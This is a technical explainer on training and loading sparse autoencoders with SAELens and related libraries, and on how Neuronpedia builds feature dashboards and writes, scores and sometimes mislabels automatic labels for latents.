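Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the penalty is λ times the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps, so shifting a threshold slightly usually has no effect on it. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. The original method, from Google DeepMind, treats the jump as a slope within a narrow band around the threshold. The SAELens maintainers find that this method needs a lot of text, ideally 2 billion tokens or more.

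They find an alternative from Anthropic a bit easier, though it has more settings. It replaces the count with λ Σ tanh(c f_i ‖d_i‖), where c is 4 by default. For a direction of length one, a latent at 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum, a latent at 1 adds 0.999 and a latent at 2 adds practically the same. Shrinking a clearly active latent therefore barely lowers the penalty. But Anthropic's SAEs with this penalty had many latents that fired on over 10% of inputs and were hard to interpret. Its later experiments suggested that these latents were less of a problem than they had seemed.

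An SAE's reconstructions can be shorter than the activations without shrinkage in the relevant sense, because a reconstruction that misses part of an activation is shorter even if the rest is exactly right. In the "Shrinkage" section of Neuronpedia's page for the Gemma SAE, the reconstructions are on average 0.92 times as long as the activations. A missing part could account for this. By Pythagoras, if an activation is 149 long and the missing piece is 60 long, the reconstruction is about 137 long, which is a ratio of 0.92. The next entry on the page, relative reconstruction bias, measures whether rescaling all the reconstructions would make them fit better. It is 1.00, which means rescaling would not help, so this SAE, a JumpReLU, shows no shrinkage in the relevant sense.

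### Dead latents

A latent that never fires takes up memory and does nothing. The warm-up of λ is one remedy. For TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues added a second loss term. They take the error that the active latents leave behind and train the dead latents to reconstruct it:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the leftover error, ê is its reconstruction from the most promising dead latents, and α is typically 1/32. This method resembles the ghost gradients that Bloom had trouble with in 2024, and it adds only about 10% to the compute. With this and other changes, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens and reported few dead latents even at that size.

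For JumpReLU, SAELens includes another of Anthropic's ideas, a very small penalty on each silent latent, proportional to how far its score is below the threshold. The penalty gives silent latents a gradient, which would otherwise be zero, and pulls the threshold and score towards each other.

Whether a latent counts as dead depends partly on how long it is allowed to go without firing. One example in the custom training guide sets the limit at 1,000 steps, or about 4 million tokens, while OpenMOSS gives 10 million tokens as typical. A latent for something rare, such as an obscure chemical, might fire once every 5 million tokens and so count as dead under the first limit but not the second.

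### Absorption and splitting

Changing the penalty doesn't help with absorption. The earlier example of the word "short" and the latent for words that begin with S shows why.

Suppose the language model represents "begins with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" as (0, 1). The token "short" has both features, so its activation is (1, 1). Another S-word, such as "snake", has the activation (1, 0) if we ignore its other features. We can compare two SAEs with two latents each, using an L1 penalty with λ = 1.

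- The faithful SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). On "short" both latents fire at 1. The reconstruction is exact and the penalty is 2.
- The absorbing SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so its second latent combines "short" with the initial S. On "short" only this latent fires, at 1.41. The reconstruction is again exact, but the penalty is 1.41.

Both SAEs do the same thing on "snake", so the absorbing SAE has a lower loss whenever "short" appears and never a higher one, and training will tend towards it. Its encoder only has to keep the S latent inactive on "short". Encoder weights of (1, −1) do this, since they give 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short".

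Absorption works here because "short" never occurs without its initial S. If the "short" feature sometimes appeared alone, as (0, 1), the absorbing SAE couldn't reconstruct it, because no positive combination of its two directions gives (0, 1). Absorption is therefore a danger mainly where one feature implies another, as a breed implies "dog" or Python implies "computer code". Researchers are also likely to want the general latent in these cases. For example, someone who used a "computer code" latent to detect code could find that it doesn't activate on the most common languages.

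TopK has the same problem. With k = 1, the faithful SAE must drop one of its two latents on "short", which gives it an error of 1, while the absorbing SAE still has no error. The problem comes from requiring few active latents, however the SAE enforces this.

Feature splitting comes from the same incentive. An SAE with spare latents can learn a separate direction for each of "short", "snake" and "sun" that combines the word with its first letter, until the general S latent is no longer needed.

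Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, counteract both by making the first latents do the job alone. With nested widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, the SAE must reconstruct each activation three times, from the first 4,096 latents, the first 8,192 and all of them, and the loss adds up the three errors. In the S example, take nested widths of 1 and 2, with the S latent first:

- In the faithful SAE the first latent alone reconstructs "short" as (1, 0), for an error of 1. Both latents together have no error. With the penalty of 2 the loss is 3.
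- In the absorbing SAE the first latent is silent on "short", so the inner reconstruction is (0, 0) and its error is 2. With the penalty of 1.41 the loss is 3.41.

The faithful SAE now has the lower loss. SAELens's version uses BatchTopK instead of λ, but the inner errors have the same effect. The loss also tends to put common, general features among the low-numbered latents. Google DeepMind used a version of this loss for *Gemma Scope 2*.

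Matryoshka SAEs take longer to train and have more settings to choose. Narrow inner levels reduce absorption but tend to make feature hedging worse. Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents and blends features that often occur together into one direction. The SAELens maintainers advise caution with very narrow inner levels.

Absorption in a real SAE is less complete than in the example. On a test based on the first letters of words, the Gemma SAE, which is not a Matryoshka SAE, has an average absorption score of 0.08. It averages 1.16 latents per letter on the same test, so most letters still have a single main latent.

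### Matching pursuit

The other six types compute all their latent scores at once, which can be misleading when directions overlap. If an SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (2, 0), the scores are 2 and 1.6. Both latents look active, though the first alone accounts for the whole activation. Training can teach an encoder to compensate for some of this overlap, but the encoder is limited by having only a single matrix multiplication.

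Matching pursuit picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that part and repeats this on the remainder. In the example, it picks (1, 0), which leaves no remainder, so it stops. In general, it stops when the remainder is small enough, it picks the same latent twice or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Matching pursuit doesn't solve absorption, since on "short" it would pick the combined direction (0.71, 0.71) in the first round. It is also easily 10 to 100 times slower than an ordinary SAE, both in training and in use. It sometimes explains more variance at the same L0, but the maintainers warn that this doesn't necessarily make the SAE better, and they advise against it as a first choice for anyone who just needs a working SAE.

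### Loading a published SAE

To load an SAE, a user calls `SAE.from_pretrained` with a release name and an `sae_id`. The release is a set of SAEs, such as `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, and the `sae_id` identifies one SAE in that set, such as `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. SAELens looks up the release in the library's registry file, which older SAELens documentation calls `pretrained_saes.yaml`, and downloads the weights from Hugging Face. The RES-JB set that Lin named is listed in the registry as `gpt2-small-res-jb`.

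The registry includes SAEs that other groups trained with other software and saved in different file formats. SAELens has a loader for each format that converts the weights to SAELens's format. In October 2025, for example, it gained support for Goodfire's SAEs for Llama 3. Users can write loaders for unsupported formats, and Decode Research invites them to contribute these to the library. An SAE trained with SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face doesn't need a registry entry, because its `cfg.json` is already in the right form. Users give the repository name as the release. SAELens's upload function puts each SAE in its own folder, and the maintainers advise naming the folder after the hook point.

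The configuration file lets other people use a set of weights. It records the input size, the number of latents, the SAE type, the hook point, the training text and the normalisation. The maintainers suggest that people training their first SAE copy the settings from the configuration of one they like.

A file like this can still be misread. Neuronpedia's page for the Gemma SAE gives its architecture as "jumprelu" and its activation function as "relu". Both are right in a way, because this version of the software treated JumpReLU as a ReLU with an added threshold. A programmer who read only the second entry and left out the thresholds would get many weakly active latents that should be inactive.

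### Plausible nonsense

An SAE accepts any input of the right size. For example, Decode Research's quick-start code gives the Gemma SAE 128 rows of random numbers, runs without an error and returns latents. Each of these latents has a page on Neuronpedia, and very likely a label.

Using the wrong hook point causes the same problem. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has the same width at every layer, so an SAE for layer 12 will process activations from layer 5 without raising an error. A mistake of one layer is harder to notice, because the stream changes only a little from one layer to the next and most of the active latents will be reasonable. It is also easy to make, because SAEs differ in where they read the stream. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs read it as it enters a layer (`hook_resid_pre`), while the Gemma SAE reads it as it leaves (`hook_resid_post`). The stream entering layer 8 is the same as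 the stream leaving layer 7, so someone who took "layer 8" to mean the same thing for both would be off by one layer for one of them.

Wrong normalisation can be just as hard to notice. In the earlier French contract example, the activation was (4, 3), and the latents for legal language and French fired at 2.5 and 1.5. Suppose a user feeds the same SAE a halved activation, (2, 1.5). Subtracting b_dec gives (1, 0.5), and adding the encoder bias of −0.5 gives 0.5 and 0. The legal latent still fires but the French one doesn't, so the user might wrongly conclude that the contract is in English. Scaling the activation up instead pushes weak scores over their thresholds and turns on latents that should be off. Users can miss both errors because the strongest latents usually still fire, and those are the ones they look at.

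The model itself can also differ between training and later use. When TransformerLens loads a model, it can simplify the weights in ways that change the residual stream but not the predictions. The SAELens maintainers say it is often best to turn off one such option, `center_writing_weights`, for training. An SAE trained with it off can then receive altered activations if a user leaves it on. OpenMOSS notes that TransformerLens also introduces small numerical differences because it reimplements each model's arithmetic, and suggests using Hugging Face's own code to avoid them.

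The simplest safeguard is to run the SAE on a few thousand tokens of ordinary text and compare its L0 and explained variance with the published figures. For the Gemma SAE these should be about 80 and 0.75. If the L0 is 900, something is wrong, even if the labels look plausible. An error of one layer might pass this check if the two layers are similar enough, so it also helps to check the hook point in the configuration.

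### What version 6 changed

The maintainers released SAELens 6.0.0 on 14 July 2025, after nearly three months of test versions, according to its release history. Before then, the training code had one long list of options for every kind of SAE, though many options applied only to some kinds. Each kind now has its own class with its own settings, so a user can't, for example, give a TopK SAE an L1 penalty that has no effect.

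The SAELens migration guide also lists options that the maintainers removed, including ghost gradients, several ways of initialising the weights and an option to fine-tune a finished SAE. The maintainers explained that so many options had been "confusing and daunting" for newcomers. As a result, a researcher who wants to repeat an older training run exactly may need to install version 5.

The update also changed some defaults, including the width of the band around the JumpReLU threshold, which increased from 0.001 to 0.05 so that more latents fall within it at each step and the thresholds move faster. The same short script could therefore produce different SAEs before and after the update.

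People who only load SAEs saw little change. `SAE.from_pretrained` used to return the SAE, its configuration and a table of how often each latent fires, but now returns only the SAE. Old code still works but triggers a warning.

The change with the widest effect was to separate SAE training from language models. The core trainer now accepts any stream of activations. The SAELens guide to custom training includes a full example with a version of GPT-2 that classifies film reviews, and a sketch for a vision model. The documentation isn't fully up to date. The main training guide gives two names for the command-line training script, one of them the old name.

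### Other training libraries

Three other open libraries do much of the same work.

EleutherAI's library for training SAEs is called sparsify. Its description, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, presents it as a lean library with few options that follows Gao and colleagues' recipe. Sparsify generates activations during training and never stores them on disk, so it scales to very large models without extra storage, but each new experiment has to generate them again. The description contrasts this with SAELens, which is a bit unfair, since SAELens also generates activations during training by default. The real difference is that SAELens lets users store them instead. Sparsify is simpler, so someone who just wants a standard SAE or transcoder has fewer ways to get it wrong.

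OpenMOSS's library, called Language-Model-SAEs until recently, is the strongest on scale. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* describes a framework that can split both the model and the SAE across many GPUs, for SAEs with millions of latents. The main SAELens guide describes nothing comparable and assumes a single GPU. OpenMOSS also supports more relatives of the SAE, including cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of several layers at once, and Lorsa, which applies the same idea to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In February 2026 OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace all the main components of a language model with sparse ones. The library also has an extra penalty against latents that fire too often. However, its guide still lists resuming an interrupted run as work in progress, while SAELens already supports it.

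SAELens and the OpenMOSS library both draw on Bloom's original MATS scripts. In *Language Model SAEs*, an early README for the OpenMOSS library, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) credit those scripts as a major inspiration for the library's design.

The last of the three, dictionary_learning, is by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller. It reads and changes activations with NNsight, which works on a model's original code, so the model doesn't have to be rewritten for TransformerLens. Ecosyste.ms lists a copy in the GitHub account of Chanin, SAELens's main developer, which suggests that Chanin has had reason to work with the code.

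SAELens stands out more for its registry than for its training code. The other libraries' descriptions focus on training and analysing one's own SAEs, and none mentions a comparable catalogue of other groups' work. SAELens also lets users train on synthetic data, in which they choose the true features and how often each one occurs. Its guide shows, for example, how to make one feature switch off another. Someone could build the S-word case this way and check whether an SAE absorbs it, which isn't possible with a real language model because nobody knows its true features.

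User counts are hard to find. *SAELens by decoderesearch*, a page on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, recorded 1,220 GitHub stars for SAELens in February 2026, up from about 1,000 the previous November. SourcePulse recorded 695 for sparsify in June 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use, and they don't count people who load SAEs through Neuronpedia without visiting GitHub. SAELens had 58 contributors as of December 2025. Decode Research still publishes new SAEs itself. Neuronpedia's Hugging Face account shows that a set for Qwen 3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, was updated around May 2026.

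## How a feature gets its page and its label

A finished SAE identifies its latents only by number. On Neuronpedia, for example, latent 2026 of the *Gemma Scope* SAE for layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B has a dashboard with the label 'instances of the word "analysis" and related phrases'. Ordinary code gathers nearly everything on the dashboard, and a language model then writes the label from a small part of it. The quality of the statistics depends on the text sample used to compute them, and the label is a guess that often nobody has tested.

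### Building the dashboard

To build the dashboards for an SAE, the software takes four steps:

1. It runs the model on a fixed sample of text and passes the activations at the hook point through the SAE. For this SAE the sample was 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, from a version of the Pile, a public text collection, without its copyrighted parts.
2. For each latent, it keeps the passages on which the latent fired most strongly and some on which it fired more weakly, with the activation on every token.
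3. It works out the latent's density, which is the share of tokens on which the latent is above zero.
4. It multiplies the latent's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which gives the tokens that the latent promotes and suppresses.

Neuronpedia gives the "analysis" latent a density of 0.080%, so it fired on about 3,800 of the 4.7 million tokens. The average latent in this SAE fires more than nine times as often, on about 0.76% of tokens, since an average of 124 of its 16,384 latents are active on each token. The lower density is about what one would expect of a latent that tracks a single word.

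The calculation in the fourth step is

w = W_U d

Here d is the latent's direction, and W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry of w is the dot product of one token's row with d, and it measures how much the direction raises or lowers that token's logit, the score from which the model computes the probability that the token comes next. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, d was (0.8, 0.6), and the rows for "analysis", "cat" and "shop" were (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). The entries would be 2.2, −0.2 and −0.6, so the latent would promote "analysis" and suppress "shop".

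The real latent's ten most promoted tokens are all forms of one word, with values from 2.23 for "analyses" with a leading space to 1.86 for "analyses" without it. Its most suppressed tokens, which include "Ordinal" and "Poppins", are unrelated, and none has a value below −0.68.

The formula only captures the direction's direct effect on the output, as if the model stopped at layer 4, but another 21 layers read the residual stream and can change the result. Gemma also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so an early latent that recognises a word such as "analysis" will often seem to promote that word, even though the model probably isn't predicting that the word will repeat.

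Promoted tokens are often less helpful than this. The latent with the same number in the layer 5 SAE has the label "sequences of tabs" on Neuronpedia. It fired on only about 380 tokens of the sample, and the tokens it promotes include "SNA" and "Majefty", which looks like a scanning error for "Majesty" in an old book. The highest value among its promoted tokens is 0.74, a third of the highest for the "analysis" latent. Someone checking the label would have to rely on the passages alone.

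The layout of these pages comes from Anthropic, which published similar ones with its 2023 research on SAEs. Neuronpedia's early dashboards used SAE Vis, McDougall's open-source version of Anthropic's pages. The 2024 post that relaunched the site, *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, referred readers to Anthropic's documentation instead of explaining how to read a dashboard.

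### How much Neuronpedia stores

Lin released more than 4 terabytes of public data with Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, including over 3 billion activations. He counted 60 million latents at the time, so each had an average of roughly 67 kilobytes of data and 50 activations. If an "activation" means a stored passage, each passage takes about 1.3 kilobytes, or 10 bytes for each of 128 tokens, which is about enough for the token's text and one number.

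Dashboards are therefore much smaller than the data behind them. At four bytes per number, the layer 4 activations for the whole text sample would fill about 43 gigabytes, while the dashboards for all 16,384 latents take up about 1.1 gigabytes at the average size. But the dashboards leave out most of the evidence. The "analysis" latent fired on about 3,800 tokens, and a page with 50 passages shows only a small fraction of them.

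The newer totals seem inconsistent. In January 2026 Neuronpedia announced dashboards for more than 64 million latents from *Gemma Scope 2*, across ten Gemma 3 models, though it was still uploading some of them. With the 2025 figure, that makes more than 124 million, which would need over 8 terabytes at the old average size. But in October 2026 the site's front page still listed "five+ terabytes" of data and a search over 50 million latents. Either the front page is out of date or the newer dashboards are smaller.

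The collection also grows in small steps. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed 14 new SAEs for models from the Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. Together they have about a million latents, all with automatic labels.

### What the explainer model sees

Using a language model to label latents is called auto-interp, short for automated interpretability. Neuronpedia's older method, `oai_token-act-pair`, follows the OpenAI research that also led to Lin's labelling game. The explainer model receives some of the passages that activate the latent most strongly, written as long lists with one token per line and its activation beside it, and describes what the active tokens have in common. GPT-4o mini labelled the "analysis" latent this way.

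The method works well enough when a latent responds to a particular word, because the word appears in the list with a high number beside it. It does worse with latents that matter for predicting the next token. In June 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a replacement for such cases, `np_max-act-logits`. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, it is an attempt to reproduce the labelling that Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. For each passage, the explainer gets only the 24 tokens around the peak, where the latent fired most strongly. It also gets lists of the peak tokens, the tokens right after them, and the ten tokens that the latent promotes most.

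Lin gave an example from the *Gemma Scope* transcoders, a latent at layer 21 that the old method described as a mix of locations, political words and code. The tokens it promoted most were all cities, and the new method labelled it "cities".

At layer 20, the old method labelled another latent "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. The new method labelled it "say 8", because the token right after the peak activation was "8" in every passage. The promoted tokens didn't help, since they were unrelated to the number 8.

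The "say 8" label implies that the latent makes the model produce an 8, but the explainer's evidence was only that an 8 always followed. The latent might act through the remaining five layers, which the promoted tokens don't reflect, or it might detect something that usually comes before an 8 without causing it. Researchers could test this by switching the latent off and checking whether the model still predicts an 8.

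The new method also gives shorter labels. For one latent, the old method gave a partly inaccurate 23-word label, and the new one gave "sounds". Short labels matter in an attribution graph, which may show dozens at once. Lin's explainer prompt lists padding phrases to avoid, and the software trims the answer afterwards. He warned that the method might miss subtle patterns across longer stretches of text, though he hadn't yet found a case where it did. He ran it on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, about 164,000 latents, and made the results the default labels in the graphs.

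Neuronpedia has since added `np_acts-logits-general`, a method that gives fewer instructions and relies on a more capable explainer to identify what matters. In November 2025, the site reported in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* that it had redone many of the *Gemma Scope* labels with this kind of explainer. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, it redid layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. The "analysis" latent at layer 4 kept its old label, and the latents at layer 17 presumably did too. A reader following a topic across layers may therefore see the labels change because the method changed.

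### Scoring a label

The simulator that scored the players' answers in Lin's game can score automatic labels too. The score is the correlation between the latent's real activations a and the simulator's predictions s:

ρ = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

A bar marks an average over all tokens in the test. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

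This score can rate an overly broad label as highly as the correct one. In an example from EleutherAI, which published its own labelling software in July 2024, a latent fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a 100-token test contains five uses of "don't stop", five of "won't stop" and no other "stop", and the latent is at 1 on those ten "stop" tokens and at 0 everywhere else. The label "the word 'stop'" makes the simulator predict exactly these ten tokens, so it scores 1.00, as does the correct label. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" makes it predict only five of them and scores 0.69.

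Now suppose that ten of the other 90 tokens are also "stop", in phrases such as "bus stop". The overly broad label now predicts 20 tokens, half of them wrongly, and its score falls to 0.67. The narrow label stays at 0.69 and the correct one at 1.00. A test with only strong passages leaves out the bus stops, which is probably part of why Lin's game favoured "the word 'cat'" over more exact answers.

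EleutherAI tested several scores that take less compute. In its detection test, a model reads the label and a mixture of passages, and tries to pick out those where the latent fires. Each latent is tested on 50 passages where it fires, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages where it doesn't. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 71% of the passages, so EleutherAI uses balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, which gives that scorer 50%.

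The fuzzing test, named after a way of testing software with faulty input, works at the level of individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked as active and must say whether the marks are in the right place. In 20 of the 70 passages, the marks are on random tokens. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. But the scorer mostly missed the misplaced marks, so a good fuzzing score mainly means that it could confirm correct ones.

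EleutherAI also asked a model to write ten new passages that fit a label, then checked whether the latent fired on them. For a significant fraction of labels, it didn't. Either the model wrote bad passages or the labels left out something required for the latent to fire, such as the "don't" before "stop".

All of these tests treat the label as a description of the text that activates a latent. EleutherAI described a latent in the small model Pythia that fires on punctuation and common function words, with no visible pattern. It promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself", so the right label is "promotes female pronouns". None of the tests can score that label properly, because it doesn't describe the text that activates the latent.

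This may explain a disagreement over whether to show the explainer the promoted tokens. EleutherAI found that such extra information didn't significantly raise its scores, and that the explainer tended to overthink and give vaguer answers. Lin found the promoted tokens very useful. He was studying late-layer latents, which are more likely to be about output, and he judged the labels by eye on examples he had chosen. EleutherAI's tests covered a broader sample but couldn't detect the benefit Lin was looking for.

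### What labelling costs

EleutherAI estimated that labeling and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (about a tenth of a cent per latent) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (just over half a cent), at July 2024 prices. It estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents per latent. Better and cheaper models have since replaced both Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

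EleutherAI also broke down the cost per million latents at July 2024 prices:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing score | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation score | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Nearly all of the saving came from scoring. Simulation used about 24,000 prompt tokens for five passages, while detection used fewer than 800, because the simulator has to handle each token separately.

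The $8,500 total is also less than a careful test would cost. The scoring prices seem to cover only five passages per latent, and the total is close to 1.5 times the sum of the first two prices for Claude. EleutherAI's detection experiments used 70 passages per latent. At that rate, scoring 1.5 million latents with Claude would have cost about $53,000, and labeling them another $5,000.

At the same 2024 prices, labels for the 64 million latents of *Gemma Scope 2* would cost about $10,000 with GPT-4o mini and $218,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simulation scores from Claude would add over $6 million. These costs may explain why Neuronpedia labels in bulk with small models and often leaves out the scores. One *Gemma Scope 2* latent, for instance, has a label about web addresses, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the note "No Scores". Visitors who need a better label can generate another on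 the page with a different method and model.

Cheaper models haven't entirely solved the problem of cost. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), Lin and Chanin still described labelling with a frontier model as potentially expensive and scoring as even more so.

### Labels from natural language autoencoders

Lin and Chanin's post described a cheaper way to get labels, which they had found more or less by accident. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced that month, is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

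Lin and Chanin gave the verbalizer an SAE latent's direction instead of an activation. For some latents it produced sensible descriptions that matched the passages that activated the latent most strongly, and sometimes the existing label. The verbalizer needs no passages, promoted tokens or carefully worded prompt, which leaves fewer arbitrary choices. It also runs on a cheaper model than the frontier models that some labelling methods use. But Lin and Chanin had no idea why it worked, and advised readers to take the results with "a massive block of salt". Natural language autoencoders also sometimes produce false statements.

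They then tried to use the pair to score labels that other methods had written. They added three scoring methods to the site, all based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

- `nla_reconstructor` turns the label into an activation and compares it with the latent's direction. The score was almost always very bad.
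- `nla_verbalizer` has the verbalizer describe the direction, converts both the description and the label into vectors with a text-embedding model, and compares those. Lin and Chanin rated it "okay".
- `nla_verbalizer_last` does the same with only the last paragraph of the description. It did slightly better, because the verbalizers they used tend to write three paragraphs and discuss the token itself in the last one. They called this "extremely hacky", since other verbalizers may not do so.

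Lin and Chanin suspect the reconstructor method has a conceptual error, probably because a latent's direction is unlike a real activation, which combines many directions. In the earlier French contract example, the activation (4, 3) and the legal direction (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the legal latent was the strongest. With 80 latents active, a single direction would usually match the activation far less closely, even with a perfect label. The verbalizer methods avoid this problem, but they compare one automatic description with another, so a label scores well if both descriptions contain the same mistake.

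In *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, volunteer contributor Francesco Zaffino (2026) mixed each direction with the average of Gemma's activations on 100 sentences in several languages to make it look more like an activation. Without this step, Gemma's verbalizer often produced text identifying the last token as "e.g.", whatever the latent was about.

Zaffino's main experiment tested whether one model's verbalizer could describe another model's latents. He chose 45 latents on varied topics from a Qwen 2.5 7B SAE that Chanin had trained. He used 1,000 sentences to fit a linear map from Qwen's activations to Gemma's, then converted the 45 latents' directions with it. For each latent, he measured how similar the Gemma verbalizer's description was to the Qwen verbalizer's, then subtracted the Gemma description's average similarity to the Qwen descriptions of the other latents.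 The difference averaged 0.16, or 0.21 when he mixed in the average activation.

Both figures are clearly above zero, so some of the meaning survives the conversion. If this holds up, a few verbalizers could serve many models, without the need to train one for each model and layer. However, Zaffino tested only one pair of models and compared the descriptions with another verbalizer's output, which may itself be wrong. The method can also mislead. In one example, it described a latent that Neuronpedia labels "food and recipes" as being about cooking mushrooms, and nobody would have suspected a mistake without the original label.

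### How labels mislead

Some bad labels are obvious. Neuronpedia has a page for each labelling method that shows 20 recent labels. On the *np_acts-logits-general* page, one label is the explainer's entire train of thought, which runs to several thousand characters and breaks off at "Let's reconsider". The text shows that the explainer's instructions asked for 3 to 20 words and no lists of tokens. Other labels on the page also break these rules. "M" is too short, and "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira" is a list, though a useful one, since anyone can see what the words have in common.

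On the page for `np_token-act-pair-logits`, an intermediate Neuronpedia method, five of the 20 labels fail to identify a pattern, including "unclear" and "seemingly random tokens in running text". This is a small sample from one layer, so the true share could be quite different. A label of "unclear" is also less harmful than a confident mistake. On the `np_max-act-logits` page, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled one latent from the first layer of Gemma 2 2B "con", while GPT-4.1 nano labeled it "science/tech". The passage shown beside both labels contains the word "non-consecutively" in a sentence from a medical study. "Con" is more plausible for such an early layer, but a visitor who saw only "science/tech" would have no reason to doubt it.

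Most labels are wrong in less visible ways. A common cause is that the explainer is given only the passages where the latent fires most strongly. EleutherAI compared labels made this way with labels based on a random sample of all the passages where the latent fired. The labels based on the strongest passages were too narrow and scored worse across the latent's whole range. Random sampling fixes this without giving the explainer more passages to read. Even so, one of Neuronpedia's methods, `eleuther_acts_top20`, uses the strongest passages.

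A small independent experiment shows how much the passages that activate a latent most strongly can differ from the rest. The LessWrong post *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* (2026) took 40 random latents from a *Gemma Scope 2* SAE with 262,000 latents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each latent in three ways, one using its five strongest passages and two using a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at the peaks of those passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then ran detection and fuzzing tests on the next ten passages, mixed with passages from other latents.

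All three methods scored close to chance. In a third test, which compared text embeddings, about 40% of the labels were closer to the passages where the latent didn't fire than to those where it did.

One of the 40 latents had a label about Redbubble, a website for selling custom prints. Its three strongest passages were about making money on Redbubble. The fourth appeared to come from a honey shop, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was about Veerappan, an Indian bandit.

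The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, and it doesn't show that 40% of Neuronpedia's labels are wrong. Labels with no information would produce about 50%, and the average differences were tiny in either direction. A general-purpose embedding model may also be bad at assessing a label such as "concessive conjunctions". The post describes its choice to label from the top five passages and test on the next ten as a mistake. But visitors to Neuronpedia do something similar when they read a label written from the strongest passages and apply it to a token on which the latent may be firing weakly.

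A label can also seem exact when its latent fires on much more than the label describes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for latents that stand for the first letter of a word, across 36 SAEs and all 26 letters. The tokens that activated the best latent roughly matched the tokens starting with that letter in only 5% of the 936 cases. In 55% of cases, the most common result, the latent fired on nearly all the right tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens overall, so only about 36% of the tokens it fired on had the right first letter.

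The extra tokens tended to have the letter near the start, so the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", names from computer code. Someone looking only at a list of B-words would have missed this.

The paper recommends scoring labels on the model's whole vocabulary, which is practical for latents that depend on a single token. For latents that depend on context, the explainer can look at counterexamples instead. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relabelled latents by showing a model ten documents where the latent fired and ten where it didn't, and telling it to consider the words before each active token too. In the "stop" example, a document that mentions a bus stop would rule out the broad label. Random documents seldom contain counterexamples this close, so the method helps less with very specific latents. EleutherAI suggested looking for them among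 passages that activate latents with similar directions.

The text sample can cause errors that no scoring method will detect. The dashboard passages for the "analysis" latent are 128 tokens long, while the SAE trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, so a latent that responds to something that develops over several pages may look inactive or meaningless. The sample can also miss rare latents. One that fires on average once every 10 million tokens has about a 60% chance of never firing in a sample of 4.7 million.

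The kind of text matters too. Dashboards for *Gemma Scope* use passages from the Pile, while the *Gemma Scope 2* page uses 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from chat datasets, about 26 times as much text. A latent for refusing a request would probably be clear from the chats, but the Pile might contain only loosely related passages, such as angry letters. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, Neuronpedia shows strong examples from chat and from other text separately, but the label may still reflect whichever set the explainer was given.

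A latent may also respond to several unrelated things, as neurons do. On Neuronpedia, one latent from an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has the label "references to updates and design-related content in the context of comics or furniture". The latent may respond to both topics, or the explainer may have combined a few passages that have little in common. Asking for one short phrase encourages the explainer to combine them. *NeuronScope* (2026) proposes dividing the work among several language-model agents, the first of which drafts a broad set of possible explanations for a polysemantic neuron. This makes sense for a latent that someone is studying closely, but making several model calls for each of 64 million latents would be expensive.

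The LessWrong post suggests spending the money selectively. The first step would be to measure how similar the passages are to one another just before the peak and just after it. If they are similar before the peak, a cheap model or a simple word count can label the latent by its input, and if they are similar after it, by its output. A stronger model would handle latents whose passages are similar only when both sides are considered, and people would review the rest. Nobody has tested the plan yet, and the Redbubble latent suggests that the sorting could go wrong if it relies on the top few passages.

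Another proposal is to train the model to explain itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to describe, among other things, what their own features represent, using existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. Labeling could take little compute once the training is done. But if the existing methods give labels that are too narrow, a model trained on them will probably give narrow labels too.

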